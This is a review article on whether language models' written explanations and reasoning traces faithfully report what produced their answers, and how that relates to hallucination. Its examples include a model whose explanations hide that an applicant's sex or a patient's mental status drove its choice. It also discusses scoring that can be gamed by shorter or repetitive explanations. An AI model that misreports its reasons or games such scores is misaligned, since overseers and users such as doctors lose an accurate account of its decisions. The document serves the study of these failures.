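# Faithfulness of language models' explanations and the risk of hallucination

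## What a faithful explanation is, and how it differs from a grounded one

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reports what produced the model's answer. A hallucination is a claim that a model presents as fact but that neither its input nor the facts of the world support. It remains unsettled whether a model that misreports its own reasons is also prone to misreporting other things, though this seems plausible. If it is, a doctor or a lawyer could treat a poor explanation as a warning about the answer. The question is hard to settle partly because much of the literature on hallucination uses "faithful" to describe how a text relates to its source instead.

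### Explanations that models write

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are language models further trained to answer people. When asked why it gave an answer, a chatbot will write a reason. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) calls such texts self-explanations and describes three forms. For example, a model that has labelled the film review "The movie was boring but visually ok" negative can explain the label by reasoning towards it in steps, by pointing to "boring" as the word that mattered, or by stating that the label would have been positive with "great" in place of "boring".

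The stepwise form is called a "chain of thought", or reasoning trace. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, applies Pythagoras to get 25 + 144 = 169, takes the square root, 13, and adds the three sides to get 30 cm. Users once had to prompt models for such steps, for instance by adding "Let's think step by step" to the question. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 write them unprompted (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*).

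*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) uses notation that distinguishes explanations written before the answer from those written after it. The order matters because a model cannot have used an explanation it had not yet written. An explanation written before the answer may have shaped it, or the model might have given the same answer anyway.

Many researchers still read traces as a record of the computation. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 recent papers involving chain of thought and used GPT-4o to sort them by how much they relied on it. In 21.7% of the papers, the central claims depended on traces reflecting models' internal computation. The same was true of 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

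### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard definitions of plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. A thesis from November 2026, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, still starts from these definitions.

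A medical example shows the difference. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that assesses two patients for heart disease. The patients differ only in age, but the model gives different answers, so age caused the difference and a faithful explanation should mention it. Now suppose the model assesses a single patient, a 68-year-old man whose record lists his age, a high cholesterol reading and normal blood pressure, but has no entry on smoking. The model rates his risk as high. It would have rated the risk as low if he had been 45 and everything else had been the same, but a normal cholesterol reading would not have changed the rating.

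Suppose the model explains its rating by the cholesterol. Any doctor would accept that explanation because cholesterol is a known risk factor, but it is still wrong about how the model reached its rating. Jacovi and Goldberg think that plausible but unfaithful may be the worst combination. Their example is a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

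They conclude from this that people should not grade faithfulness by reading explanations, a rule that a good deal of later work has ignored. Graders don't know how the model reached its answer (if they did, nobody would need the explanation), so they end up grading plausibility. The grade also should not depend on whether the answer is correct, because a wrong answer has causes too, and an explanation can report them accurately. Barez and colleagues list soundness, meaning logically correct reasoning, among their conditions for a faithful trace, but then relax it because the model may itself have reasoned badly.

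No explanation will pass a strict test on every input, because an explanation is shorter than the process it describes and leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore call for judging faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no. Researchers still disagree about how much an explanation may omit. Barez and colleagues want it to identify all the causally important factors. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a text in ordinary language compresses the reasoning, so a trace with a factor missing may be incomplete without being unfaithful. That seems right for small factors. If the rating had depended mainly on the patient's age and only very slightly on blood pressure, an explanation could omit blood pressure for brevity, but not age.

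Nobody can directly observe how a model makes a decision, so every measure of faithfulness is a proxy. One common method is to edit the input and check whether the explanation mentions the edit.

### Describing the answer and driving it

Researchers who study explanations use "faithfulness" for two different questions. The explanatory question is whether the text describes the model's decision, and the causal question is whether the answer depends on the text. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) links each question to a line of experiments. To test causal dependence, researchers damage the reasoning trace, for example by inserting an error, and see whether the answer changes. To test the description, they plant a misleading cue in the prompt and see whether the trace mentions it.

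*CASE* (2026) defines faithfulness in purely causal terms. A process is faithful if the instruction z influences the answer y only through the trace x. This amounts to p(y | z, x) = p(y | x), which means that once the trace is known, the instruction doesn't help predict the answer.

The heart patient shows how far this is from an accurate description. His age might prompt the model to write a trace about his cholesterol, and the model might then base its answer on the trace alone. By the definition in *CASE*, this process is perfectly faithful, yet the trace never mentions the age that prompted it. Or the model might settle on "high risk" as soon as it has processed his age, and then write, correctly, that his age determined the answer. Deleting that sentence would not change the answer.

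Both patterns occur in practice. Lewis-Lim and colleagues gave eight models multiple-choice questions and measured, after each step of the trace, how much probability the model put on its eventual answer. They also planted cues, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. In some of the smaller models, which had been trained on a stronger model's traces, traces that never acknowledged the cue still steered the model towards the cued option. In models that had learned to reason by reinforcement learning (training by reward), the probability was often high from the start and stayed flat, even when the trace credited the cue. The study covered only two kinds of cue and multiple-choice tasks, but it shows that a trace can have either property without the other. "Faithfulness" without a qualifier is best kept for the explanatory property, since a doctor who asks for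 a reason wants to know what decided the rating.

### Hallucination, and why it happens

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three dates, all wrong. They also asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials the model answered two or three, when the correct answer is one.

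The prompt with the spelling question contained the answer, while the prompt about the birthday contained nothing that could have helped. Researchers draw a related distinction between intrinsic hallucinations, which distort what the source contains, and extrinsic ones, which add something a reader could not infer from it. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez et al., 2020) applied these terms to machine-written news summaries.

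A model can add a true claim that is not in its input. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) gives the example of a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, a date that is absent from the reference text but may be right. True additions were rare in the news summaries, where Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of the extrinsic material was wrong. A claim is grounded if the input supports it, whether or not it is true. If the model wrote that the 68-year-old smokes, the claim would be ungrounded even if he does, because the record has no entry on smoking. It would be a hallucination only if he does not smoke, though many papers count every ungrounded claim as a hallucination.

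As for why models do it, Kalai and colleagues locate the origin in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns the statistics of its text. They compare writing with a simpler task: given a statement, say whether it is valid. The test items are half valid statements and half randomly chosen errors. Any language model can serve as a judge in this task if one counts a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The rate at which the model writes errors then obeys

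err ≥ 2 · err_valid − |V|/|E| − δ

where err_valid is its error rate as a judge, |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures how badly calibrated its probabilities are. For a question like a birthday, with one right date and 364 wrong ones, the two subtracted terms are small. What remains is that a model writes errors at least about twice as often as it misjudges them. Birthdays follow no pattern, so nobody can judge an unfamiliar one, and errors follow even if the training text contained none. One consequence is a rough forecast: if 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

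Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because they give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the model's score but never lower it.

This account does not involve explanations. In the birthday case, the model also had no input to neglect, so theories that attribute hallucination to neglect of the input cannot explain that case.

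### One word for two relations

Hallucination researchers also use the term "faithfulness", generally to mean groundedness. Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, define it as consistency with the provided source and call it an antonym of hallucination, which makes "more faithful models hallucinate less" a tautology. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*, use it to mean agreement with the source or with a known correct answer. *FaithLens* (2025) has the neatest test, which counts a claim as faithful to a document if an ordinary reader would agree that the claim is true according to the document. None of these definitions concerns how the model arrived at the claim.

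Wang and colleagues separate "input faithfulness" from "reasoning faithfulness" and remark that many researchers confuse them. The two are easiest to confuse when the text under study is a reasoning trace. For example, *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) reports correct answers alongside "unfaithful" chains of thought, meaning chains with steps that the supplied passage contradicts or fails to support. The word could be misread as a claim that the chains misreport the model's reasons, but these ungrounded chains may or may not be accurate about what produced the answers.

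An explanation of the decision about the heart patient can be only grounded, only faithful, both, or neither. We judge groundedness by comparing what the explanation says about the patient with his record, and faithfulness by comparing what it says about the decision with how the decision was made.

| The model attributes its rating to | What happened | Grounded? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| his age | age decided the rating | yes | yes |
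| his cholesterol | age decided the rating | yes | no |
| his smoking | the model wrongly assumed that he smokes, and the assumption decided the rating | no | yes |
| his smoking | age decided the rating, and the smoking is an afterthought | no | no |

Neither property implies the other. The cholesterol explanation is grounded, since it matches the record, but it is not faithful. The smoking explanation is faithful because the model did use the smoking habit, even though it was wrong to assume it.

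Grounded but unfaithful explanations are fairly common in practice. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, studied systems that retrieve documents, answer from them and cite them. Asked for the capital of Germany, such a system may answer from what it learned in training and then cite a retrieved document that happens to agree. The citation is correct, but the document played no part in producing the answer. In their experiments, up to 57% of citations were added after the fact in this way. Their definition of faithfulness, however, also requires a citation to be correct. Applied to explanations in general, that rule would lose the useful distinction between faithful and grounded, because an honest report of an assumed smoking habit could never count as faithful.

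### Four versions of the link

The suspicion that unfaithful explanations and hallucinations are related can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

The overlap claim is that an unfaithful explanation is itself a kind of hallucination. This is plausible when the explanation states a false cause. "His cholesterol is high" is true, but "that is why I rated his risk as high" is a false statement about the model, and so about the world. An explanation that lists a few true findings and leaves out his age, however, may assert nothing false. Barez and colleagues similarly distinguish traces that assert a decision process other than the one that produced the answer from traces that are merely "lossy, not false". To support the overlap claim, a study would have to score faithfulness and hallucination separately and count how many unfaithful explanations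 state a false cause rather than omit a true one.

The prediction claim, that a poor explanation signals an answer likely to be wrong or unsupported, is more useful if it holds. Testing it requires a faithfulness score for each answer, a separate check of the answer, and a correlation between the two that holds among equally hard questions. It also requires checking that the score measures faithfulness, because an explanation's appearance alone can signal an error. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the system, even though none of its explanations reflected how it had decided.

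The shared-cause claim is that both failures occur because the model relies too little on its input. Evidence for it would have to measure that reliance directly and show that both failures increase as reliance decreases, preferably in an experiment that deliberately reduces it. The claim can hold for at most part of each problem, because the model that cited cholesterol did rely on the record, specifically the man's age, but misreported what it had relied on, and the model that invented birthdays had no record to rely on.

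The intervention claim is that making explanations more faithful will lower hallucination. Only an experiment can support it, because faithfulness and hallucination could be correlated even if changing one had no effect on the other. Researchers would have to raise faithfulness, verify that it rose and that the explanations did not just become more convincing, and compare hallucination rates with those of a model that received the same amount of other training. The smoking example gives some reason to doubt the claim, since a perfectly faithful explanation would leave the model's false assumption uncorrected. It would, however, give the doctor a chance to notice the error, since she can ask the patient whether he smokes.

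Some papers define hallucinated explanations as unfaithful ones. *Catch Me If You Can* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, on questions about time and quantity, and marked an explanation as hallucinated if it was "plausible but unfaithful". This makes the claim that hallucination and unfaithfulness overlap true by definition, so the paper's results can't be evidence for or against it.

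Their scoring adds a second problem, because it ignores what produced the answer. The faithfulness score starts at one point and adds a point for each of four features: the explanation reuses at least 30% of the question's keywords, it contains the model's answer, its consecutive steps share enough words, and it has a connective such as "because". An explanation that cited the patient's cholesterol could get all five points by repeating enough of his record, even if cholesterol played no part in the answer. The model averaged 4.32 out of 5, and Sahoo and colleagues found a hallucination rate of 0.5%. The rate is probably low partly because the plausibility score rewards some of the same features, so few explanations can score high on plausibility and low on faithfulness. The definition of hallucination would also miss the kind of invention that a doctor most needs to catch. If a model assumed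 that its patient smokes, relied on that assumption and said so, its explanation would be faithful and so would not count as a hallucination.

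## Editing the input and checking whether the explanation mentions the edit

If a small edit to a model's input changes its answer, the edit played some part in the new answer, and a faithful explanation of that answer should mention it. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into the counterfactual test. Anyone who can send questions to a model can run the test, because it requires no access to the model's internal workings.

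### Inserting a word

One example comes from e-SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second ("entailment"), contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). In this pair, the first sentence describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument with his symphony, and the second reads "A tall person in a suit." The model answered "neutral" and explained that not all men are tall.

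Atanasova and colleagues then inserted "blue" before "suit", and the answer changed to "contradiction", which is sensible because the man's suit is black. But the new explanation was "A man is not a tall person." It fails the test because it doesn't mention "blue", the word that changed the answer.

Most insertions don't change the answer, so the researchers trained a second model to propose words likely to change it, and they also tried random adjectives and adverbs. The tested models were versions of T5-base, which is tiny by current standards. For up to 37% of e-SNLI items, the researchers found at least one insertion that changed the answer without appearing in the explanation. The figure reached 52% on ComVE, where the model picks which of two sentences defies common sense, and 59% on CoS-E, a set of multiple-choice commonsense questions.

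These figures do not estimate how often explanations are unfaithful. A longer search would find more failures, and an item passes by default if no insertion changes the answer. Such a pass is evidence that the answer is stable, but not evidence about whether the explanation is faithful. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, found that no insertion changed the answer on 10% to 70% of items for instruction-tuned models (models trained to follow requests).

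What a successful insertion proves is also uncertain, because "blue" might have changed the answer indirectly, by shifting the weight the model gave to other words. Atanasova and colleagues accept this possibility but expect it to be rare, and they would still want the explanation to mention the edit. That is reasonable, because an explanation that mentions "blue" tells the reader something true about the decision even if the word's effect was indirect.

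A more damaging problem, which Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, is that a model can pass the test every time by repeating its entire input as the explanation. Suppose a model explained the heart patient's rating by repeating his whole record. The explanation would mention his age, which decided the rating, but also his cholesterol and blood pressure, so the doctor couldn't tell which of them mattered.

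### Crediting explanations for what they leave out

A useful explanation names the parts of the input that change the answer and leaves out the parts that do not. Siegel and colleagues therefore tried many insertions, most of them unimportant, and checked whether explanations mentioned the influential insertions more often than the rest.

They also replaced the yes-or-no question of whether the answer changed. An edit that moves an answer's probability from 49% to 51% can flip the model's choice, while an edit that moves it from 1% to 49% may not, although its effect is far larger. Siegel and colleagues measured the effect by the total variation distance between the model's probabilities before the edit, P, and after it, Q:

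TVD = ½ · Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The sum runs over the possible answers x. The distance is 0 if no probability moved and 1 if all of it moved to answers that previously had none. In one e-SNLI pair, three people ride in a carriage pulled by four horses, and the second sentence says that the horses are scrawny. Inserting "joyous" before the first "horses" gave a distance of 0.7, so 70 percentage points of probability moved from some answers to others. The model, Llama 2 70B, explained that the horses "are joyous, so they are not scrawny", which is dubious reasoning but does mention the edit.

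The Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT) measures the correlation, across many edits, between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word (1 if it does, 0 if it does not). A score of 1 would mean that mentions match influence perfectly, and a score near 0 means that a mention carries no information about the word's influence.

The two tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. When Llama 2 70B answered first and explained afterwards, its explanations omitted an answer-changing word in 29% of cases on e-SNLI and 24% on ECQA, another set of commonsense questions. The ECQA explanations therefore did better on the original test, but their CCT was only 0.08, compared with 0.41 on e-SNLI. The ECQA explanations mentioned influential words mainly because they were long and repeated much of the question.

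Computing CCT requires the model's answer probabilities, which companies often do not release. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, proposed a simpler version, Phi-CCT, which is the correlation between two yes-or-no variables: whether the edit changed the answer, and whether the explanation mentioned the edit. Suppose that a researcher makes 100 edits, with these results:

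| | Explanation mentions the edit | Explanation omits the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Edit changed the answer | 15 | 5 |
| Edit did not change the answer | 20 | 60 |

The score multiplies the two cells where explanation and influence agree, subtracts the product of the two where they disagree, and divides by the square root of the product of the row and column totals:

φ = (15 · 60 − 5 · 20) / √(20 · 80 · 35 · 65) = 800 / 1,908 ≈ 0.42

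The original counterfactual test uses only the top row, where 15 of 20 explanations mention the edit, and would give 75%. If the model always mentioned the edit, the top row would become 20 and 0, and the test would give 100%. The bottom row would become 80 and 0, leaving one column empty, so the numerator and denominator of Phi-CCT would both be zero. The correlation is then undefined, and researchers have to count it as zero. If the model left out just one of the 80 unimportant edits and mentioned everything else, it would score 0.05. Siegel and colleagues proved more generally that, on a large enough sample, a model whose mentions are unrelated to influence has an expected score of zero on both CCT and Phi-CCT. This matters if developers reward a model for a high score during training, as some have done with Phi-CCT.

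Ignoring the probabilities seems to lose little. Across the models, tasks and prompts in the 2025 study, Phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variance in CCT, compared with 9% for the original counterfactual test.

Both correlations have their own weakness because they depend on how often the edits change the answer. In the example, explanations mentioned 75% of influential edits and 25% of the others. If those rates stayed the same but only 1.4% of edits were influential, Phi-CCT would drop from 0.42 to about 0.13, although the explanations would be no worse. Such a low rate is realistic, since random insertions changed Qwen2.5-72B's answer only 1.4% of the time on ComVE. When influential edits are so rare, needless mentions lower the score more than omissions, so a model can raise its score just by writing shorter explanations.

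Siegel and colleagues therefore proposed another measure, F-AUROC. They ask a model for explanations of several lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", and plot the share of influential edits mentioned against the share of uninfluential edits mentioned. The score is the area under the curve, which is 0.5 if mentions are unrelated to influence and 1 if they perfectly distinguish influential edits from uninfluential ones. Explanations at the single length in the table would score 0.75 however rare the influential edits were.

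They applied these measures to 75 models and found that larger models, and models that did better on the tasks, gave more faithful explanations. This finding resembles the prediction claim, that poor explanations signal poor answers, but it compares whole models. A more capable model may both answer and explain better, but that would not help a doctor decide which of one model's answers to doubt. She could not use phi-CCT to decide either, because it is a single number for a whole set of edits.

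The trend may also have a less encouraging cause. On commonsense questions, people and capable models probably rely on much the same parts of the input, so a model that has learned to write what a person would say may describe its own decision correctly by coincidence. Its explanations would then be wrong when its real reasons are ones that people would not expect or approve of. In one such case from the study, Qwen2.5-72B had to judge whether "An older man is outdoors" follows from a text in which he sweeps the ground while somebody else enters a building. It was almost certain that the answer was "neutral". When "greyish" was inserted before "building", it gave "entailment" a probability of 94%. Its explanation cited only the sweeping, and a human reader would find nothing wrong with it.

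Researchers can test explanations by removing an object from a picture, much as they can by inserting a word. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) applies both kinds of test to eight models that answer questions about images. The researchers used an image editor to erase one object, such as a backpack, and compared the models' answers and explanations for over 5,000 pairs of pictures. Because editing software can leave traces that affect an answer, they also ran pictures through the editor without removing anything, and found smaller shifts than when they removed an object.

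The yes-or-no scores were often close to perfect because the formula counts a failure only when the answer changes and the explanation omits the object. If 5% of removals changed the answer and the model never mentioned any of the objects, it would still score 95%. The correlational version was more informative. It showed that models sometimes omitted an object whose removal had shifted the answer a great deal and mentioned one whose removal had hardly mattered. Explanations written after the answer reflected the objects' influence better than reasoning traces written before the answer. The measurements are somewhat noisy. In a manual check of 141 examples, the picture edit and its description were correct in 88%, and the detection of mentions was correct in 92%.

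### Editing ideas instead of words

When a model prefers one job applicant to another, people usually want to know whether attributes such as sex or experience influenced the choice. Inserting random adjectives is poorly suited to testing this, since information about an attribute may be spread over several words. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) instead edit whole attributes, which they call concepts.

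In one experiment, researchers asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman, each with suitable skills. In 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the applicants' sexes and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills, but never sex.

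To find such cases systematically, Matton and colleagues have a second model, GPT-4o, list the concepts in a question and rewrite the question with one concept removed or changed. They put each version to the model under test 50 times. The causal effect of a concept C in question x is the average distance between the answers to the rewritten questions and the answers to the original:

CE(x, C) = average over the rewrites x′ of D(answers to x′ ‖ answers to x)

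D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. The next step is to compute how often the explanations imply that the concept mattered, with GPT-4o again reading them. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation, across its concepts, between a concept's effect and how often the explanations imply that it mattered. Unlike CCT, this method gives a score for each question, which is necessary for testing the prediction claim.

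Fifty answers are too few to measure a small effect precisely, and a question may contain only three or four concepts to correlate. Matton and colleagues therefore estimate the effects for all questions together in a Bayesian hierarchical model. They assume that concepts of the same category, such as wealth and sex under "identity", affect answers by a similar amount throughout a dataset, though not necessarily in the same direction. If identity has strong effects in most questions, the estimate for a question with noisy data moves towards a strong effect too. They use a second hierarchical model to estimate the correlations in the same way. The drawback is that a truly unusual question will look more typical than it is.

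They tested three models on 30 questions designed to provoke social bias and 30 questions from medical licensing exams. The ranges in brackets are 90% credible intervals, which have a 90% probability of containing the true value if the statistical model is right.

| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
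| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The oldest and weakest model ranked first on both sets, contrary to the trend with size that Siegel and colleagues found. But with only 30 questions, the intervals overlap so much that the ranking could easily be due to chance. All three models are also well out of date now. The individual cases are more informative than the averages.

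One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements, the rich man double-checks the oven temperature, and the model must say which man is generally incompetent. All three models nearly always answered that this was undetermined, and the GPT models explained that the behaviour was ambiguous. When Matton and colleagues removed the details about wealth, both GPT models often picked the man who had asked for help. His behaviour was still just as ambiguous, so ambiguity cannot fully explain why they had declined to choose. Matton and colleagues attribute the refusals to safety training, which discourages judgments about people whose social group is stated. For GPT-4o, wealth had by far the largest effect of any concept in the question (0.64), but its explanations never mentioned wealth.

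GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the same question, although wealth also had a considerable effect on its answers (0.28, against 0.37 for the men's tasks) and its explanations mentioned wealth only 2% of the time. The score was high because the explanations always cited the tasks, which affected the answers most. Explanations can therefore have a fairly high correlation while omitting the influence that a user would most want to know about.

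In one medical question, the model had to choose the long-term treatment for a 19-year-old woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, insisted that she was fat and refused hospital meals. Her mental status on arrival had the largest effect of any concept on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer (0.32), but the model's explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07. The score for this question was −0.27, though with an interval from −0.75 to 0.22. A doctor would find an explanation that cites vital signs plausible, as with high cholesterol as the reason for the heart patient's rating.

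The method depends heavily on GPT-4o, which sometimes makes mistakes in its edits. It also changes one concept at a time, which can give misleading results when concepts are correlated. If a record gives both a patient's age and the fact that he is retired, for example, deleting the age may change little because the model can still infer it. The age would then seem unimportant, and a faithful explanation that cited it would score lower. Word insertion has a similar problem. If the input already contains a sufficient reason for an answer, adding a second one will barely change the probabilities, even if the model relies on both.

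### The objection that these tests measure only consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that tests of this kind do not measure faithfulness, because they only compare outputs with other outputs. A model might produce its answer and its explanation by different internal processes, and the two could still agree whenever a researcher checks. Consistency would then be necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

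As evidence, they ran various tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks, and the results varied widely. For LLaMA 2 7B on e-SNLI, the share of explanations that passed as faithful ranged from 1% on a test that plants a suggested answer in the prompt to 65% on the counterfactual test. GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, scored 100% on some tests and 0% on others, largely because its answers hardly changed, whatever the researchers did.

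The disagreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the tests address the causal question while the counterfactual test addresses the explanatory one. A model can do well on one question and badly on the other even if all the tests are correct.

The argument about internal processes is harder to dismiss, but its strength depends on what the explanation claims. "I rated his risk as high because of his age" is a claim about the input, and changing only the age tests it directly, without any need to know which of the model's parameters produced the rating. But if the explanation is "I first estimated his ten-year risk and then compared it with a threshold", it describes an intermediate step, and no edit to the record can establish that the model made that estimate.

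Parcalabescu and Frank offer an alternative, CC-SHAP, which compares how the model used the input when answering with how it used the input when explaining. It measures this use with Shapley values, an attribution method from game theory. A word's Shapley value is how much its presence raises the probability of the output, averaged over cases where different subsets of the other words are hidden. A long input has too many subsets to try them all, so CC-SHAP samples them.

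The calculation yields one list of contributions for the answer and another for the explanation, averaged over the explanation's words. Each contribution is divided by the total size of all contributions in its list. CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if they have the same proportions and lower the more they differ. Suppose that age, cholesterol and blood pressure contributed 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 to the heart patient's rating, but 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 to the explanation. The similarity is

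(0.8 · 0.1 + 0.1 · 0.8 + 0.1 · 0.1) / (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.17 / 0.66 ≈ 0.26

CC-SHAP requires no edits by a helper model and scores each answer individually, which takes about four minutes of computing per answer. In experiments, the scores were mostly close to zero. For explanations written after the answer on e-SNLI, they ranged from −0.11 to 0.18, and chat models usually scored higher than their base models. Among the existing tests, the counterfactual test agreed with CC-SHAP most often.

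CC-SHAP, however, ignores what the explanation says. If age contributed heavily to a rating and the model wrote "his age played no part in the rating", the word "age" in the record might also contribute heavily to that sentence, and the false explanation could score high. Parcalabescu and Frank class CC-SHAP as another measure of self-consistency, though one closer to the model's workings, and do not claim to have solved the problem.

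### Looking inside the model

Yeo and colleagues accept the objection but think Shapley values are a poor remedy. Hiding random parts of a sentence produces fragments unlike anything in the model's training data, and its outputs on them may reveal little about how it handles normal text. They tested this on ComVE with a small Gemma 2 model, using pairs of statements in which changing a few words turned a sensible statement into nonsense. When they gave the model the sensible version, Shapley values ranked those words above the rest in only 12% of cases. Activation patching, the method they prefer, did so in nearly 95%.

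Activation patching tests which of a model's internal values, computed for each word at each layer, are important for its answer. In one e-SNLI example, two girls decorate a tree in a room with blue curtains, and the model must say whether one can infer that the curtains are red. The researchers run the model on this text and record all the internal values. They then run it again with "blue" changed to "red", which reverses the correct answer. They repeat this second run but copy in the recorded values for one word at one layer. If the original answer regains much of its probability, those values were important for it.

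Repeating this for every layer, and for every word from the edited one onwards, gives a grid of effects for the answer. The same procedure gives a grid for the explanation, and the score, called Causal Faithfulness, is the cosine similarity between the two grids. The score therefore reflects both which words mattered and where in the model the processing happened. Instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models generally scored higher than their base versions. For instance, the largest base model scored 0.39 on ComVE, and its tuned version scored 0.51.

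Examining a model's internal values has not ended the disagreement between measures, though. On CoS-E, the tuned models with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters had almost the same Causal Faithfulness scores (0.39 and 0.37) but very different CC-SHAP scores (0.89 and 0.15). Activation patching also has the same limitation as CC-SHAP, because it can show that the answer and the explanation drew on the same internal values, but not that the explanation describes those values correctly.

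*NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) tries to close that gap by comparing what an explanation says with what the model's internal values represent. It mostly uses questions that need two steps. For example, to name the home country of the director of the film *Persona*, a model should first identify Ingmar Bergman and then Sweden. The model answers and explains its answer, and a second model extracts the intermediate name from the explanation. The researchers then apply Patchscopes, a technique that decodes internal values into words, to the layers where earlier research had located the first step. The explanation counts as faithful if the name it gives appears in the decoded words from those layers.

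In one case, a model answered correctly and gave the linguist Morris Halle as the intermediate step, while the decoded values pointed to Noam Chomsky. Editing the input cannot check a claim like this, so decoding internal values answers the strongest part of Parcalabescu and Frank's objection, though not all of it. Finding "Bergman" among the internal values shows that the model had represented him, but the model might still have gone directly from the film to the country. For classification tasks, Bhan and colleagues can also perform a stronger check by altering the internal representation of a concept and measuring whether the answer changes.

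The score is the share of the concepts named in an explanation that prove to matter inside the model, so it doesn't penalize omissions. If the heart patient's rating depended mostly on his age and only slightly on his blood pressure, an explanation that named only blood pressure could still get full marks. The original counterfactual test has the opposite bias. It would detect that omission but wouldn't penalize any amount of irrelevant material.

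Mayne and colleagues take a more practical approach that avoids the dispute, judging an explanation by whether it helps someone predict the model's other answers.

### Whether the explanation is true

None of these faithfulness scores depends on whether the explanation's claims are true. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that an illogical explanation scores as well as a sensible one if it contains the right words. Their word matching would even count "it is irrelevant that the suit is blue" as a mention of the inserted word. If the model had justified its answer about the blue suit by inventing a rule that symphony players can't wear blue, it would still have passed the counterfactual test.

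The same applies to the heart patient. His record has no entry on smoking, but an explanation that cites his age and adds that he smokes would still pass a test that edits his age. A high score on these tests therefore does not rule out hallucination, and a study that reports only such scores cannot support any of the four claims about the link. It also needs to check the explanation's statements separately.

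Bhan and colleagues come closest to providing one, because they also grade whether the intermediate name is the right one. They report faithfulness separately for right and wrong final answers as well, which bears on the prediction claim:

| Model | Faithful when the answer was right | Faithful when the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48% | 58% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61% | 55% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 69% | 60% |
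| Mistral 7B | 51% | 33% |

In three of the four models, explanations were more often faithful when the answer was right, but the gap was large only for Mistral. In the smallest model, explanations were more often faithful when the answer was wrong. The comparison also does not control for difficulty. A model is more likely to know the director of a famous film, represent the name clearly and get the country right, so familiarity alone could produce the pattern. The gaps in the larger Gemma models were six to nine points, so a doctor or other user would gain very little by treating an unfaithful explanation as a sign of a wrong answer.

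## Predicting a model's other answers from its explanation

A doctor who knows why a model rated one patient's risk as high should be better at predicting how it will rate the next patient. Suppose the model rated a 68-year-old man's risk as high because of his age. If its explanation cites his age, she will correctly expect a lower rating for a similar man of 45. If the explanation cites his cholesterol instead, she will wrongly expect the same rating for both men. Mayne and colleagues' measure therefore counts an explanation as more faithful the more it helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions.

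A model can pass the counterfactual test by repeating its whole input, but repetition doesn't help on this measure because the observer has already seen the input. Unlike many earlier studies, the measure also doesn't rely on planting misleading cues in prompts. Mayne and colleagues point out that the strongest models now tend to ignore such cues, which leaves those studies with little to measure.

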